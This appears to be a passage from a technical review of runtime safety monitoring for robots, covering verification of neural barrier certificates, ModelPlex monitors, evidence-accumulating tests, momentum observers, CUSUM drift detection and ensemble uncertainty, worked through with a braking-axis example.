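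Verifiers bound the network's outputs over whole regions of inputs. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, 2x − 1). If x lies between 0 and 1, then 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, and the neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. The verifier feeds these limits into the next layer and continues to the network's output. The resulting interval contains every possible output, but it can be much too wide. If two neurons both output x and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1 because it doesn't track the shared input. Cutting the region in half narrows the range for each half to between −0.5 and 0.5. Linear bound propagation avoids the problem in this example by carrying each limit forward as a linear function of x, so the two terms cancel.

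Barrier conditions also involve the gradient of the network, which is harder to bound. The chain rule gives the gradient as a product of matrices, one per layer, and Vertovec and colleagues replace each product of two uncertain quantities with linear upper and lower bounds. They combine these with bounds on the dynamics into a set of linear inequalities for each region. If the inequalities hold, the barrier condition holds at every state in the region. Otherwise, the bounds may be too loose, so the program divides the region and tries again. Vertovec and colleagues report that this method handles larger networks than satisfiability solvers, which search for a counterexample to the exact nonlinear condition.

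Bounds can also prove that a certificate is wrong. Cao and colleagues checked a barrier B that they had trained for a two-variable oscillator. For one state, they divided the possible disturbances into 400 cells and bounded the network over each cell. The expected next value of B was at least 0.1328 and the present value was at most 0.1267, so B is expected to increase from that state, which is enough to reject the certificate.

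The computation needed rises steeply with the number of state variables, because halving a region along every axis produces 64 pieces in six dimensions and 16,384 in fourteen. More generally, checking the conditions to a precision c on a grid takes about (L/c)ᵈ points in d dimensions if B and the dynamics change by at most L per unit of distance (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025, *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*).

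They also measured the cost on a simulated satellite that approaches another one, a problem with six state variables, using a recent verifier called SEEV:

| Barrier network | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hidden layers of 8 neurons | valid | 50 s |
| 4 hidden layers of 8 neurons | valid | 253 s |
| 8 hidden layers of 16 neurons | no answer | over 2 hours |
| 16 hidden layers of 16 neurons | invalid | 6 s |

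The largest network took the least time because the verifier could stop at the first counterexample. These figures come from one verifier and one problem, and other methods may scale further. Still, a seven-joint arm has more than twice as many state variables as the satellite, even without counting the payload or brake temperature. Cao and colleagues trained barriers for a simulated robot arm with 134 input variables and did not try to verify them in advance. For robots with this many variables, much of the checking must be done during operation.

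### ModelPlex: monitors derived from the proof

A useful safety monitor checks the proof's assumptions during operation, because they can fail before the carriage crosses its limit. Monitoring only the safety condition would raise the alarm at the crossing itself, which is too late. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes a method, first published in 2014, that derives such monitors from the proof automatically.

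Their running example is a water tank with level x and maximum level m. At least once every ε seconds, a controller chooses the flow f, where a negative flow drains the tank. The model has a safety proof provided that the controller only chooses flows with

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

since even the largest permitted inflow, kept up for the whole interval, raises the level no higher than m. To obtain the monitor, a theorem prover tries to show that the model could have led from one set of sensor readings to the next. It cannot show this for arbitrary readings, so some conditions remain unproved, and these conditions become the monitor. If x is the earlier level and x⁺, f⁺ and t⁺ are the later level, the flow and the elapsed time, they are

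−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε, x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0

If the first reading satisfies the proof's starting condition and every later pair of readings passes this test, the run so far is consistent with the model and the safety proof applies to it. The difficult logical work happens in advance, so during operation the computer only has to put numbers into a formula.

The test just described is the **model monitor**, which runs at the start of each control cycle. On the braking axis, after a carriage brakes from 1 m/s for 0.1 s, the monitor would require its speed to be between 0.78 and 0.82 m/s. With the worn brake, the speed is 0.9 m/s, so the monitor reports a breach.

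Real sensors are noisy, so a monitor built on exact equations would constantly raise false alarms. Mitsch and Platzer therefore include sensor error, clock drift and actuator disturbance in the model before they derive the monitor. This tolerance can also let a fault go undetected. If each speed reading on the axis may be wrong by 0.01 m/s, two readings taken 0.1 s apart during braking should differ by 0.16 to 0.24 m/s. The worn brake produces a difference of at most 0.12 m/s, so the monitor still catches it. But for readings 0.01 s apart, the permitted difference runs from −0.002 to 0.042 m/s. The worn brake's true difference of 0.01 m/s is well inside that range, so the monitor can miss the fault cycle after cycle.

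The **controller monitor** checks each command before it reaches the motors. On an axis with a control cycle of 0.01 s, it would let the carriage continue at 1 m/s only if at least 0.288 m remained, which covers 0.01 m of travel in the coming cycle and the longest stopping distance of 0.278 m. The monitor needs only the controller's output, so the controller can be an unverified learned planner. However, the monitor cannot detect a worn brake, because its rule assumes a deceleration of at least 1.8 m/s².

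A model monitor detects a deviation only after it has occurred, when the machine may already be unsafe. The **prediction monitor** therefore checks whether the current command would keep the system safe until the next cycle, even if the physics deviated from the model by any amount up to a stated bound.

If any of the three tests fails, the verified controller's command replaces the working controller's. Mitsch and Platzer tried this on a simulated tank with a controller that ran every 2 seconds. At 4 seconds the controller commanded too much inflow, the controller monitor rejected the command, and the fallback drained the tank. Between 12 and 14 seconds, an unmodelled inflow of 0.05 entered the tank. The controller monitor did not react because every command was permitted, but the model monitor detected the excess at the next reading and triggered the fallback in time.

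The response came in time because the disturbance was small. The guarantee requires that the monitors run at least once every ε seconds, that sensor errors stay within their stated bounds, and that the real physics deviates from the model by no more than a known amount. Mitsch and Platzer state that without the last condition, no monitor can guarantee safety and the fallback is only a best effort.

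Suppose the carriage on the braking axis starts to brake with 0.3 m left, and the worn brake fails the model monitor's check after 0.1 s. The carriage has then covered 0.095 m and is still moving at 0.9 m/s with 0.205 m to go, so it needs a deceleration of nearly 2 m/s². A fallback that applies the same worn brake cannot provide this, but a second, independent brake could. The engineers could also set the deviation bound low enough to include 1 m/s², but then the carriage would have to start braking 0.5 m before the limit from its first day in service. A less restrictive precaution is to apply the brake for a tenth of a second while the limit is still far away, so that the model monitor can test it.

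The monitors take little computation to run. The controller monitors for models of a cruise control, a ground robot and a speed-limit system contained between 78 and 163 arithmetic, comparison and logical operations, and the faster version of the software derived each monitor in less than 24 seconds. The 2014 version simplified its monitors with unverified software and then had to prove them correct again, which took more than 1,000 seconds for the cruise control and the robot. People wrote the equations in all of these models by hand. For a learned self-model, the model monitor could check whether each measurement falls within an error bound of the network's prediction, but someone would first have to prove the system safe for that network and that bound.

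### Verifying a neural certificate along the robot's path

Most of the states that a full verification covers are states the robot will never visit. Henzinger and colleagues therefore check the certificate during operation, and only where the robot might soon be. In each cycle their monitor does the following:

1. It reads the current state.
2. It computes a region that contains every state the robot could reach within a set horizon, using the model and the known limits on the commands.
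3. If this region touches an unsafe state, it looks for the part of the certificate's boundary, where B = 0, that lies between the robot and the danger.
4. It checks the barrier conditions there and in the neighbouring parts of the region, and triggers a fail-safe response if they do not hold.

The fourth step is fast because the networks use rectified linear units, neurons that output either zero or a linear function of their inputs. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive neurons, the network is linear, and the barrier conditions become a few linear inequalities. The monitor moves from one pattern to the next by switching a single neuron.

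On the satellite problem, checks took less than 16 milliseconds on average, even with a horizon of 200 steps (20 seconds), which is well within the 100-millisecond control cycle. But the guarantee requires every check to finish within one observation interval, and Henzinger and colleagues warn that checks require more computation when the satellite flies close to the certificate's boundary.

The horizon also affects how many problems the monitor finds. For the 16-layer network that SEEV had rejected, the monitor reported a violation in 5 of 323 runs with a 40-step horizon and in 181 with a 200-step horizon, although the certificate was equally wrong in every run. A short horizon misses defects further ahead. Lengthening it adds many states that the satellite would never have entered, so some of the 181 alarms probably concerned defects that did not matter on that flight.

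The second step is the weak point when a robot's dynamics drift. The monitor predicts the reachable region from a model of the dynamics, so if a thruster or brake has weakened, its prediction is wrong in the same way as the controller's. The method can detect a certificate that does not fit the model, but it does not test whether the model still describes the robot accurately.

### A test that accumulates evidence

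Cao and colleagues test the certificate directly against observed motion, without any model of the dynamics. Their monitor uses the random version of the barrier, in which the expected value of B must never rise. A single rise proves nothing, because chance alone will sometimes push B up. The monitor therefore keeps an evidence score M, which starts at 1, and updates it after every step:

Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ(1 + λδ), where δ = B(xₜ₊₁) − B(xₜ)

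The score grows when B rises and shrinks when B falls. The factor λ sets how strongly the score responds to B, and the monitor must set λ before it observes the next value of B. The alarm sounds when M reaches 1/α.

The score works like a gambler's money. If the certificate is valid, the expected value of δ is zero or negative, so each step is a fair or unfavourable bet. A gambler who starts with 1 euro, makes only such bets and can never go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 euros, because with a higher chance, stopping at 20 would give an expected gain. With α = 0.05 the threshold is 20, so the probability of a false alarm during an episode is at most 5%, however long the episode lasts and however often anyone checks the score.

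Suppose λ = 5 and B rises by 0.02 at every step. Each step then multiplies the score by 1 + 5 × 0.02 = 1.1. The alarm sounds once 1.1ⁿ ≥ 20, or n ≥ ln 20/ln 1.1 ≈ 31.4, which takes 32 steps. If B rises by only 0.01 per step, it takes 62 steps. If B alternately rises and falls by 0.02, each pair of steps multiplies the score by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so the score slowly shrinks. A fixed λ of 5 is valid only if B can never fall by more than 0.2 in one step, because a larger fall would make the score negative. Cao and colleagues avoid this restriction by never letting λ exceed 1/B. Within that limit, their monitor raises λ when B has recently been rising consistently and sets it to zero when B has recently been falling.

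In this example, the alarm can also come too late. B rises by 0.64 in 32 steps. If it starts at 0.4, it reaches 1 after 30 steps. When B is 1 or higher, the certificate no longer rules out that the robot is in an unsafe state.

The 5% limit applies to each episode separately. If every stop of the braking axis counts as an episode and the axis stops once a minute, the limit allows up to 72 false alarms a day. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in 1,000 episodes below 5% would require α = 0.00005 in each episode. This raises the threshold to 20,000, and in the example above the alarm comes after 104 steps instead of 32. The older CUSUM test also accumulates evidence over time, but in the robot application that Cao and colleagues cite, its threshold was set from successful runs, which their own monitor does not require.

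They tested the false alarm rate with 1,000 starting states, 1,000 runs from each and 400 steps per run, at α = 0.05. For the one-variable system above, whose certificate is valid, the worst starting state produced alarms in 0.9% of its runs. A two-variable oscillator, also with a valid certificate, produced no alarms. They then made the oscillator's certificate invalid by adding a random push from step 100 onwards, and 82% of the starting states had alarm rates above 5%. With a simpler monitor, which sounds the alarm when B has grown to 20 times its initial value, only 18% did.

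The pushed oscillator never left its safe region in these runs. Even with a stricter threshold early in each run, 47% of the runs ended in an alarm. These alarms were correct, because the certificate was invalid. The monitor detects that an assumption of the proof has failed, and a machine can keep working safely long after that. A run can also become unsafe without triggering an alarm, because a valid certificate with B(x₀) = 0.16 allows up to a 16% chance of becoming unsafe.

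Stopping at an alarm can still make operation safer. In a second oscillator with an invalid certificate, 43% of the runs left the safe region, and stopping each run at its alarm reduced this to 23%. Cao and colleagues also tested the monitor on a simulated robot arm controlled by π₀.₅, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They injected six faults, such as commands rotated by 90° or a constant force of 25 N on the hand, and counted a run as unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace. Of the 180 faulty runs, 83 were unsafe without intervention and 19 with a protective stop at the alarm. The stop did not help the arm complete its task, which it did in 10 of the faulty runs with the stop and 12 without it. Computing B and updating the score took 0.43 milliseconds per step.

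None of the 30 fault-free runs raised an alarm, but by the rule of three this is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 10%. To get earlier alarms, the group had set α to 0.1 and lowered the threshold at the start of each run, which raised the mathematical limit on the false alarm rate to about 27%. That limit holds only if the barrier is valid for the healthy arm, and the barriers came from 20 training runs per task and were not verified. With a constant threshold, which restores the 10% limit, 40 of the faulty runs became unsafe instead of 19.

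The stop failed most often when the arm moved fastest. In the drawer task under the 25 N force, and in the bowl task with commands rotated by 137° or 180°, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps (just under two seconds), before the score reached its threshold.

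## Detecting drift from prediction errors

The barrier monitor of Cao and colleagues tests a safety certificate, so it can miss drift that has not yet brought the robot closer to danger. A more direct test uses the residual, the gap between the self-model's prediction and the measurement. In each cycle, the monitor compares it with its normal average and spread:

z = (residual − healthy average) / healthy spread

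The residual's average and standard deviation come from recordings made while the robot was working properly. A z of 3 means that the residual is three standard deviations from that average, whether the sensor measures angles, currents or temperatures.

Suppose a sensor on the braking axis measures deceleration 50 times a second with a spread of 0.2 m/s². Wear reduces the deceleration from 2.0 to 1.7 m/s², but the model still predicts 2.0. The residual, taken here as predicted minus measured deceleration, averages 0.3 m/s², so z averages 1.5. The wear breaks the premise of the safety proof, but a carriage that starts braking 0.3 m before the limit still just stops in time, so the monitor can report the drift before it causes an accident. A healthy brake also produces a z of 1.5 or more in about one reading in 15, so a single reading is not enough to establish drift.

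### The momentum observer

Residuals come from model-based fault detection, a branch of control engineering older than learned self-models. De Luca's *Detection and isolation of robot actuation faults (and collisions)* distinguishes detection (recognising that a fault has occurred), isolation (finding out which one) and identification (working out how it develops over time).

The obvious residual for a robot joint, the difference between predicted and measured acceleration, is noisy on most robots because they measure only position, and differentiating position twice amplifies the noise. If each position reading on the axis has an error of 0.1 mm, acceleration calculated from three successive readings at 50 Hz has an error of about 0.6 m/s², nearly a third of the braking deceleration. At 1,000 Hz the error is about 245 m/s². *Multi-Momentum Observer Contact Estimation for Bipedal Robots*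 cites this noise as the reason for comparing expected and observed momentum instead, because calculating momentum requires only speed.

At each time step, the software in *Multi-Momentum Observer Contact Estimation for Bipedal Robots* (2024) updates an estimate of the robot's momentum and compares it with the measured value. For the carriage, the momentum is p = mv, and it changes at a rate equal to the total force. Let F be the force that the controller believes the motor and brake are applying, and F_ext any force it does not know about. The observer computes

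r(t) = K [ p(t) − p(0) − ∫₀ᵗ (F + r) dt′ ]

Differentiating both sides and substituting dp/dt = F + F_ext gives

dr/dt = K (F_ext − r)

The residual r therefore moves towards the unexplained force and closes 63% of the gap in 1/K seconds. With K = 50 per second, it closes 95% of the gap in 60 milliseconds. A larger K makes the observer faster but lets more noise through.

If the controller commands a braking force of 40 N on a 20 kg carriage and the worn brake delivers only 34 N, r settles at 6 N. It would also settle at 6 N if the brake were working properly and somebody were pushing the carriage forwards with 6 N.

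A robot arm needs the same calculation with one entry per joint. *Steerable and Reactive Grasping Through Modular Design with a Three-Point Interface* (2026) gives it as

r(t) = K [ p(t) − p(0) − ∫₀ᵗ (τ − τ_g + Cᵀq̇ + r) dt′ ], where p = M(q)q̇

Here q and q̇ are the joint angles and speeds, M describes how the arm's mass is distributed in its current posture, τ is the motor torque, τ_g is the torque due to gravity, and the term with C accounts for the forces that moving links exert on one another. The robot hand in that work uses r to detect when a finger touches an object, registering contact when the finger has almost stopped and the estimated outside torque exceeds a threshold.

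The method began as a test for broken motors. *Actuator failure detection and isolation using generalized momenta* (De Luca and Mattone, 2003) tried it on a simulated two-joint robot, including cases where both motors failed at once. *An Identification Scheme for Robot Actuator Faults* (De Luca and Mattone, 2005) extended it to estimate how a fault develops over time. Other researchers use the same residual to detect collisions with people, and *Robot Collisions* (Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer, 2017) reviews that field.

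The pattern of residuals across the joints helps to tell a fault from a collision. As *Real Time Collision Detection and Identification for Robotic Manipulators* (2018) explains, a collision makes the residuals non-zero for the joints between the base and the point of contact. A weak motor affects only its own joint's residual. A knock on the forearm can therefore usually be told from a weak motor, because it shows up at both the shoulder and the elbow. But a knock on the upper arm shows up only at the shoulder, just as a weak shoulder motor does. In *Detection and isolation of actuator faults and collisions*, Gaz, Cristofaro and De Luca designed residuals to separate faults from collisions on a two-link robot with a flexible forearm, but tested them only in simulation.

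Joint torque measurements are sometimes not enough to determine the force and position of a contact. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) points out that a contact on a two-joint leg moving in a plane has three unknowns (two force components and one position), but the joints provide only two torque measurements.

The observer also treats every error in its own model as an outside force. *Proprioceptive External Torque Learning for Floating Base Robot* (2023) states that robots with high gear ratios and no joint torque sensors need an accurate friction estimate, because friction can make up most of the joint torque. *A Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Contact-Rich Robot Manipulation* (2022) reports that the residual of a freely moving arm is not zero in practice. Its controller therefore assumes contact only when the residual exceeds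 a threshold, and choosing that threshold is a statistical problem.

### Single readings and accumulated evidence

The simplest rule is to raise an alarm when one reading has a z above 3. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, a healthy brake causes a false alarm about once in 740 readings, or every 15 seconds. A threshold of 3.88 reduces false alarms to one in 19,000 readings, but the worn brake then takes 115 readings on average to set off the alarm, which is 2.3 seconds of braking spread over about four stops.

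CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, does better because it adds up weak evidence. E. S. Page published the method in 1954 for industrial inspection. After each reading, the monitor updates a score S, which starts at zero:

S = max(0, S + z − k)

It raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. With k = 0.5, a healthy brake lowers S by 0.5 per reading on average. Taking the maximum with zero stops S from becoming negative during a long healthy period, which would delay the detection of a later fault. With the worn brake, z averages 1.5, so S rises by about 1 per reading and exceeds h = 8 at around the ninth reading, after 0.17 s.

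The best k is halfway between the healthy average of z and its average after the smallest change worth detecting. On this axis, that change is a fall to 1.8 m/s², the lowest deceleration the proof allows. This fall raises the average z from 0 to 1, so k should be 0.5.

A standard approximation gives the average number of readings before an alarm:

N ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²), with Δ = average z − k and b = h + 1.166

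The formula gives about 19,000 readings for the healthy brake (Δ = −0.5) and 8.7 for the worn brake (Δ = 1).

| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Average delay with the worn brake |
|---|---|---|
| One reading with z > 3 | 15 s | 0.3 s |
| One reading with z > 3.88 | 6 minutes | 2.3 s |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 8 | 6 minutes | 0.17 s |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 17 | about 860 hours | 0.35 s |

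A false alarm every six minutes would make most machines unusable. Raising h to about 17 reduces the rate to roughly one per 1,000 hours but only doubles the delay, because each additional unit of h multiplies the time between false alarms by about 2.7 and adds one reading to the delay. A single-reading rule with an equally low false alarm rate would need more than 20 minutes of braking to detect this wear.

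Doubling the delay still leaves the carriage less room to stop. If the alarm sounds after 0.17 s, the carriage is moving at 0.7 m/s and has about 0.15 m left of its original 0.3 m. If the alarm sounds after 0.35 s, about 0.05 m is left. The carriage still stops in time in this example, but a slightly weaker brake would leave the controller almost no room to respond.

For large faults, however, the single-reading rule is faster than CUSUM. If the brake delivers only 1 m/s², z averages 5, and the single-reading rule with a threshold of 3.88 usually raises the alarm at the first reading. CUSUM with h = 17 needs about four readings. Engineers can run both rules together, but their false alarms add up, as they do when engineers monitor many sensors. If a robot has 96 independent channels, each with its own CUSUM at h = 17, a false alarm occurs about every nine hours, compared with every 860 hours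 for a single channel.

### When the errors are not independent

The figures in the table assume independent, normally distributed errors. Real residuals often keep the same sign for several readings in a row, because a sticky patch of rail or a sensor filter affects them all. If each error carries over half of the previous one, the random part of a long sum has three times the variance it would have with independent errors. The same approximation suggests that CUSUM with h = 8 would then raise a false alarm every few seconds instead of every six minutes.

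One remedy is to subtract half of the previous z from the current one and monitor the remainder. This restores independence, but it also removes half of the shift that the worn brake causes. After the remainder is rescaled to a spread of 1, the shift is 0.87 instead of 1.5, and detection at h = 8 takes about 21 readings instead of 9. Detection takes longer because correlated readings contain less information than the same number of independent ones.

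Occasional extreme errors can cause false alarms, since one corrupted reading with a z of 9 would lift S past 8 on its own. Capping z at 3 prevents this, but detecting the half-worn brake then takes at least four readings.

Since nobody knows the exact distribution of the errors, engineers should also replay healthy recordings through the monitor and count the alarms. By the rule of three, supporting a claim of at most one false alarm per 1,000 hours takes 3,000 hours of healthy recordings without an alarm.

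### Fixed and rolling baselines

The monitor also needs the average and spread of prediction errors from a healthy axis for comparison. With a fixed baseline, recorded once, for example when the axis enters service, the monitor can detect wear however slowly it develops. But it also raises false alarms when the normal error level changes for harmless reasons, such as cold grease on a winter morning.

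Yang's agent was still learning, so its prediction loss kept changing even when the simulated robot did not. The detector therefore used a rolling baseline, calculated as the average and spread of the last 100 loss values, excluding the five most recent. It recorded one value every 100 simulation frames and used CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 8. When Yang doubled gravity, the detector raised an alarm 200 to 1,000 frames later in three runs, with no false alarms beforehand, and the agent then retrained its model. Yang did not test gradual drift.

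A rolling baseline can hide slow wear because it falls along with the readings. Suppose the braking axis's deceleration drops steadily from 2.0 to 1.7 m/s² over 30 days, and the monitor compares each reading with the average of the past day. That average lags the brake by about half a day, in which deceleration drops by only 0.005 m/s². The resulting z averages 0.025, far below k = 0.5, and stays there as long as the wear continues at this pace. With a fixed baseline, z would average 0.5 after ten days. If the axis stops once a minute, CUSUM with h = 17 and a fixed baseline would usually raise an alarm within the first week, while the brake still delivers more than 1.9 m/s².

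A sudden fault can also become part of a rolling baseline. If nobody responds to the alarm, readings from the damaged brake fill the averaging window within a day, and z returns to around zero. An engineer can avoid both problems by using the rolling baseline to detect sudden changes and checking the rolling average against its value at commissioning. To reduce false alarms from the fixed comparison, the engineer can store a separate commissioning value for each range of temperature and load.

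### RAPT on a humanoid robot

*RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) uses prediction errors to monitor a much more complicated robot, the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. The monitor runs 50 times a second alongside the learned controller and does not change the controller's commands.

The team first used trained controllers to run simulated G1 robots through walking, two dances and throwing. They then trained a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one reading to the next, on these healthy runs to output an expected value μ and a spread σ for every sensor channel. The walking version predicts the next readings from the previous readings and commands, so it is a self-model. The dancing and throwing versions instead compress the readings and reconstruct them, on the assumption that unfamiliar readings will be reconstructed inaccurately.

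Each channel's score is the negative log-likelihood of its reading. For a normal distribution, this is

score = ½z² + ln σ + constant, with z = (reading − μ)/σ

The score contains the same standardised residual as before, but the network re-estimates the spread, σ, at every moment. If a channel always shakes when a foot strikes the ground, its σ can be large at each strike and small between strikes.

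Munn and colleagues set the alarm thresholds on the real robot using three healthy one-minute runs. One rule raises an alarm if any channel's score exceeds its highest calibration value by more than five standard deviations. A second rule applies a similar limit to the average score over all channels, with a margin of three standard deviations. An optional third rule checks whether the readings stay within fixed ranges.

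The rule for combining channel scores matters most. In tests of 48 versions of the network, using the highest channel score instead of the average raised the detection rate by 14 percentage points. A fault often affects only a few channels, so averaging dilutes it. If one of 96 channel scores rises by 48, the average rises by only 0.5.

For the simulated comparison, the team injected 15 kinds of fault, including sensor errors, changed motors and delays. They set every detector to raise a false alarm in 0.5% of healthy episodes. The results table shows that RAPT detected 72% of the faulty episodes on average over the four tasks, against 38% for the best competing method. That is a gain of 34 percentage points, although the abstract gives it as 37%. Episodes last up to 20 seconds in the walking data that the team released as the *RAPT G1 OOD Benchmark*. At that length, a false alarm in 0.5%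 of episodes means about one per 67 minutes of walking, which is still far too often for a humanoid that has to work a whole shift.

The hardware test consisted of 78 trials, 63 with a fault or disturbance and 15 without. RAPT detected 56 of the 63, or 89%, and raised a false alarm in one of the 15 healthy runs. With so few trials, the true detection rate could plausibly be between 79% and 95%, and the false alarm rate per run between 0.2% and 32%. The healthy runs lasted one to ten minutes. Half of the longer ones took place the day after calibration. This is some evidence that the thresholds remain usable overnight, but not that they remain usable after a month of wear.

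In an earlier version of the paper, adding the neural network to the simple range check raised the number of faulty trials detected from 15 to 18 out of 24. The network alone detected 16. It picked up contacts with walls and small stumbles during which every reading stayed within its permitted range. It also revealed an incorrect controller setting in the robot's wrists.

RAPT takes 1.63 milliseconds of computing time per cycle. Its detection delay is a separate quantity that depends on how quickly the score rises after a fault, which varies with the fault. This delay cannot be calculated from the released robot recordings because they do not include the times at which the faults began. Several of these recordings contain only 1 to 22 readings because the fault made the robot unstable at once, so even an immediate alarm would have left less than half a second to respond.

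Three minutes of calibration provide 9,000 readings per channel, too few to show much about events rarer than one in 9,000. The margin of five standard deviations has to make up for this, but it also makes the rule insensitive to weak, steady faults. If the errors were normally distributed with constant spread, the threshold would be at a z of nearly 5. A fault that shifts z by 1.5 would then take about half a minute or longer to cross it, whereas CUSUM would detect the fault in a fraction of a second. Munn and colleagues acknowledge that their calibration rule can miss subtle faults, and they tested only one type of robot for short periods.

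Calibrating on the real robot also cancels any constant difference between the simulation and the hardware. This prevents false alarms, but if a joint was already worn during the three calibration runs, its wear becomes part of the healthy baseline. To avoid this, the team can first calibrate on simulated data, which leaves the difference visible, and check the robot before recording the calibration runs.

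### Checking a planned movement against the commands

A monitor can also compute a residual before the robot moves. Or (2026), in *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?*, proposes a gate that checks a planned sequence of states and commands and rejects it if it seems physically impossible. The kinematic part of the gate looks only at the path. It checks whether each state is reachable from the earlier ones in the available time, and whether the speed changes too abruptly. The dynamic part checks whether the commands would produce the path:

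dynamics residual = |(planned next state − model's prediction) / model's spread|

An ensemble of five neural networks produces the prediction and spread. When a network forecasts several steps at once, the gate also compares this forecast with one made by chaining shorter forecasts. It divides each result by its permitted value and rejects the plan if the largest ratio exceeds a threshold.

To test the gate, Or used PushT, a set of recordings of an object being pushed across a flat surface, and altered some of the recorded movements in six ways, such as delaying the motors or pairing a path with the wrong commands. Or measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen invalid plan scores higher than a randomly chosen valid one. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5.

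| Check | AUC |
|---|---|
| Plain one-step prediction error | 0.982 |
| Dynamics residual | 0.972 |
| Full gate | 0.957 |
| Uncertainty of the networks alone | 0.828 |
| Kinematic checks alone | 0.592 |

The kinematic checks did little better than chance because many of the invalid paths were smooth. On the braking axis, a carriage that slows at 1.7 m/s² likewise follows as smooth a path as one that slows at 2.0 m/s², and its deceleration is wrong only if it doesn't match the braking command.

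Adding the kinematic checks to the dynamics residual made the gate slightly worse overall. In Or's replay of recorded movements, the full gate blocked 87.7% of the invalid plans and wrongly replaced 8.5% of the valid ones, while the dynamics residual alone blocked 87.1% and wrongly replaced only 2.5%. However, the full gate also gives a reason for each rejection by reporting which condition had the highest ratio. Or did not test the gate on a physical robot, and the altered recordings may be easier to recognise than real faults.

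The gate can miss drift because it checks each plan against a model that learned from past movements. If both the planner and the gate use a deceleration of 2 m/s², a plan to stop within 0.25 m passes even when the brake is worn. To detect the wear, the monitor has to use the measured next state in the formula instead of the planned one.

### Faults that stay hidden until the robot moves

Measurements reveal a fault only when the robot uses the affected part. If a motor has lost 30% of its torque, the momentum observer's residual for that joint is 30% of the commanded torque, which is 12 Nm when the controller commands 40 Nm but only 0.3 Nm when it commands 1 Nm. Friction errors can easily mask the smaller residual. At zero commanded torque the residual is zero, so no threshold can reveal the fault.

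Some weak motors can be detected while the robot is standing still. A shoulder joint needs torque to hold up an outstretched arm, so a weak motor there can be detected when the arm sags. A joint that turns about a vertical axis does not have to work against gravity, so the same fault may go undetected until the arm swings. Sensor faults can also go undetected at rest. A joint sensor stuck at its last value is correct until the joint moves, though a complete absence of the usual noise may reveal the fault.

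On the braking axis, the monitor should update the CUSUM score S only during stops. A normal stop from 1 m/s lasts half a second and supplies 25 useful readings, so if the axis stops once a minute, more than 99% of its readings contain no information about the brake. Including those readings would erase the evidence from each stop, because S falls by 0.5 per reading when z averages zero, and a score of 8 is gone after about 16 readings. If S stays unchanged between stops, the monitor can detect even a brake that has weakened only to 1.9 m/s². This takes about 84 readings at h = 8, or three to four stops.

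If the robot seldom uses a part, the controller can activate it just to test it. A 0.1 s brake test like the one suggested for the model monitor provides five readings and slows the carriage by less than 0.2 m/s. With a deceleration of 1.7 m/s², two such tests are usually enough to trigger the alarm at h = 8, and about four are needed at h = 17. Each test takes some time and wears the brake a little.

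A test pulse checks the brake only in its present condition. A brake that loses force when hot will pass a test run while it is cold, and a gripper motor too weak for a heavy load may pass with the gripper empty. Engineers therefore need to list the dangerous faults and decide which movement, load and temperature would reveal each one. A fault that no scheduled movement reveals reduces the diagnostic coverage, which is the share of dangerous faults that the monitoring detects in time.

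## Using the model's own uncertainty as a warning

A controller can compute a residual, the difference between a prediction and a measurement, only after the robot has moved. The model's estimate of its own uncertainty comes with the prediction, so the controller can use it to reject a command before sending it to the motors. How well this works depends on why the model is uncertain.

### Noise and missing data

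Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the machine or its sensors, such as the 0.2 m/s² spread of the deceleration readings on the braking axis, and collecting more data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the correct model, usually because the training data contain too few examples like the current situation. Recording more stops could reduce this uncertainty, for example by showing how the carriage brakes with a load it has not carried before.

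An ensemble of neural networks gives an estimate of each. Every network predicts an average μᵢ and a noise variance σᵢ². Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, give the usual formula for combining them:

total variance = average of the σᵢ² + variance of the μᵢ

The first term estimates the noise. The second term measures how much the networks disagree, and it estimates the epistemic part. Suppose five networks predict the deceleration of the braking axis for two loads:

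| Load | Five predictions (m/s²) | Noise term | Disagreement term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common in the training data | 1.98, 1.99, 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 | 0.04 | 0.0002 |
| Heavier than any in the training data | 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 | 0.04 | 0.052 |

The networks have to extrapolate for the heavy load, and they do so differently because each started training from different random weights. The standard deviation of their predictions rises from 0.014 to 0.23 m/s², and a controller could respond by approaching more slowly. This works only if the load is one of the networks' inputs. Otherwise, the networks make the same predictions for a heavy carriage as for a light one.

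### When every network makes the same mistake

An ensemble cannot reveal a weak motor or a worn brake in a familiar movement, because every network learned from the old body. The half-worn brake shows how large the hidden error can be. With the common load, the five networks still predict between 1.98 and 2.02 m/s², but the true deceleration y is now 1 m/s². If μ̄ is the average of the predictions, their mean squared error is

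average of (μᵢ − y)² = (μ̄ − y)² + variance of the μᵢ = 1 + 0.0002

Software can calculate the last term, the disagreement, from the predictions alone, but the term before it requires the true value. Here, the disagreement accounts for only one five-thousandth of the squared error.

Networks can make the same mistake even when the body has not changed. Jiménez and colleagues trained ten networks on a curve that oscillates sharply at one end, where the data contain almost no noise. All ten smoothed over the oscillations, so they disagreed little there, and their noise estimates included the resulting errors. This could also weaken a residual monitor such as RAPT, which divides each prediction error by the spread the network predicts. If that spread is too large, a real fault looks smaller.

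The ten networks also shared one set of training data. When Jiménez and colleagues trained 200 networks on 20 separate data sets, the predictions varied more than the ordinary ensemble had indicated. They recommend treating an ensemble's disagreement as a lower limit on the epistemic uncertainty and using held-out data to check for errors the networks share. But held-out data collected before the brake wore down would not reveal the wear.

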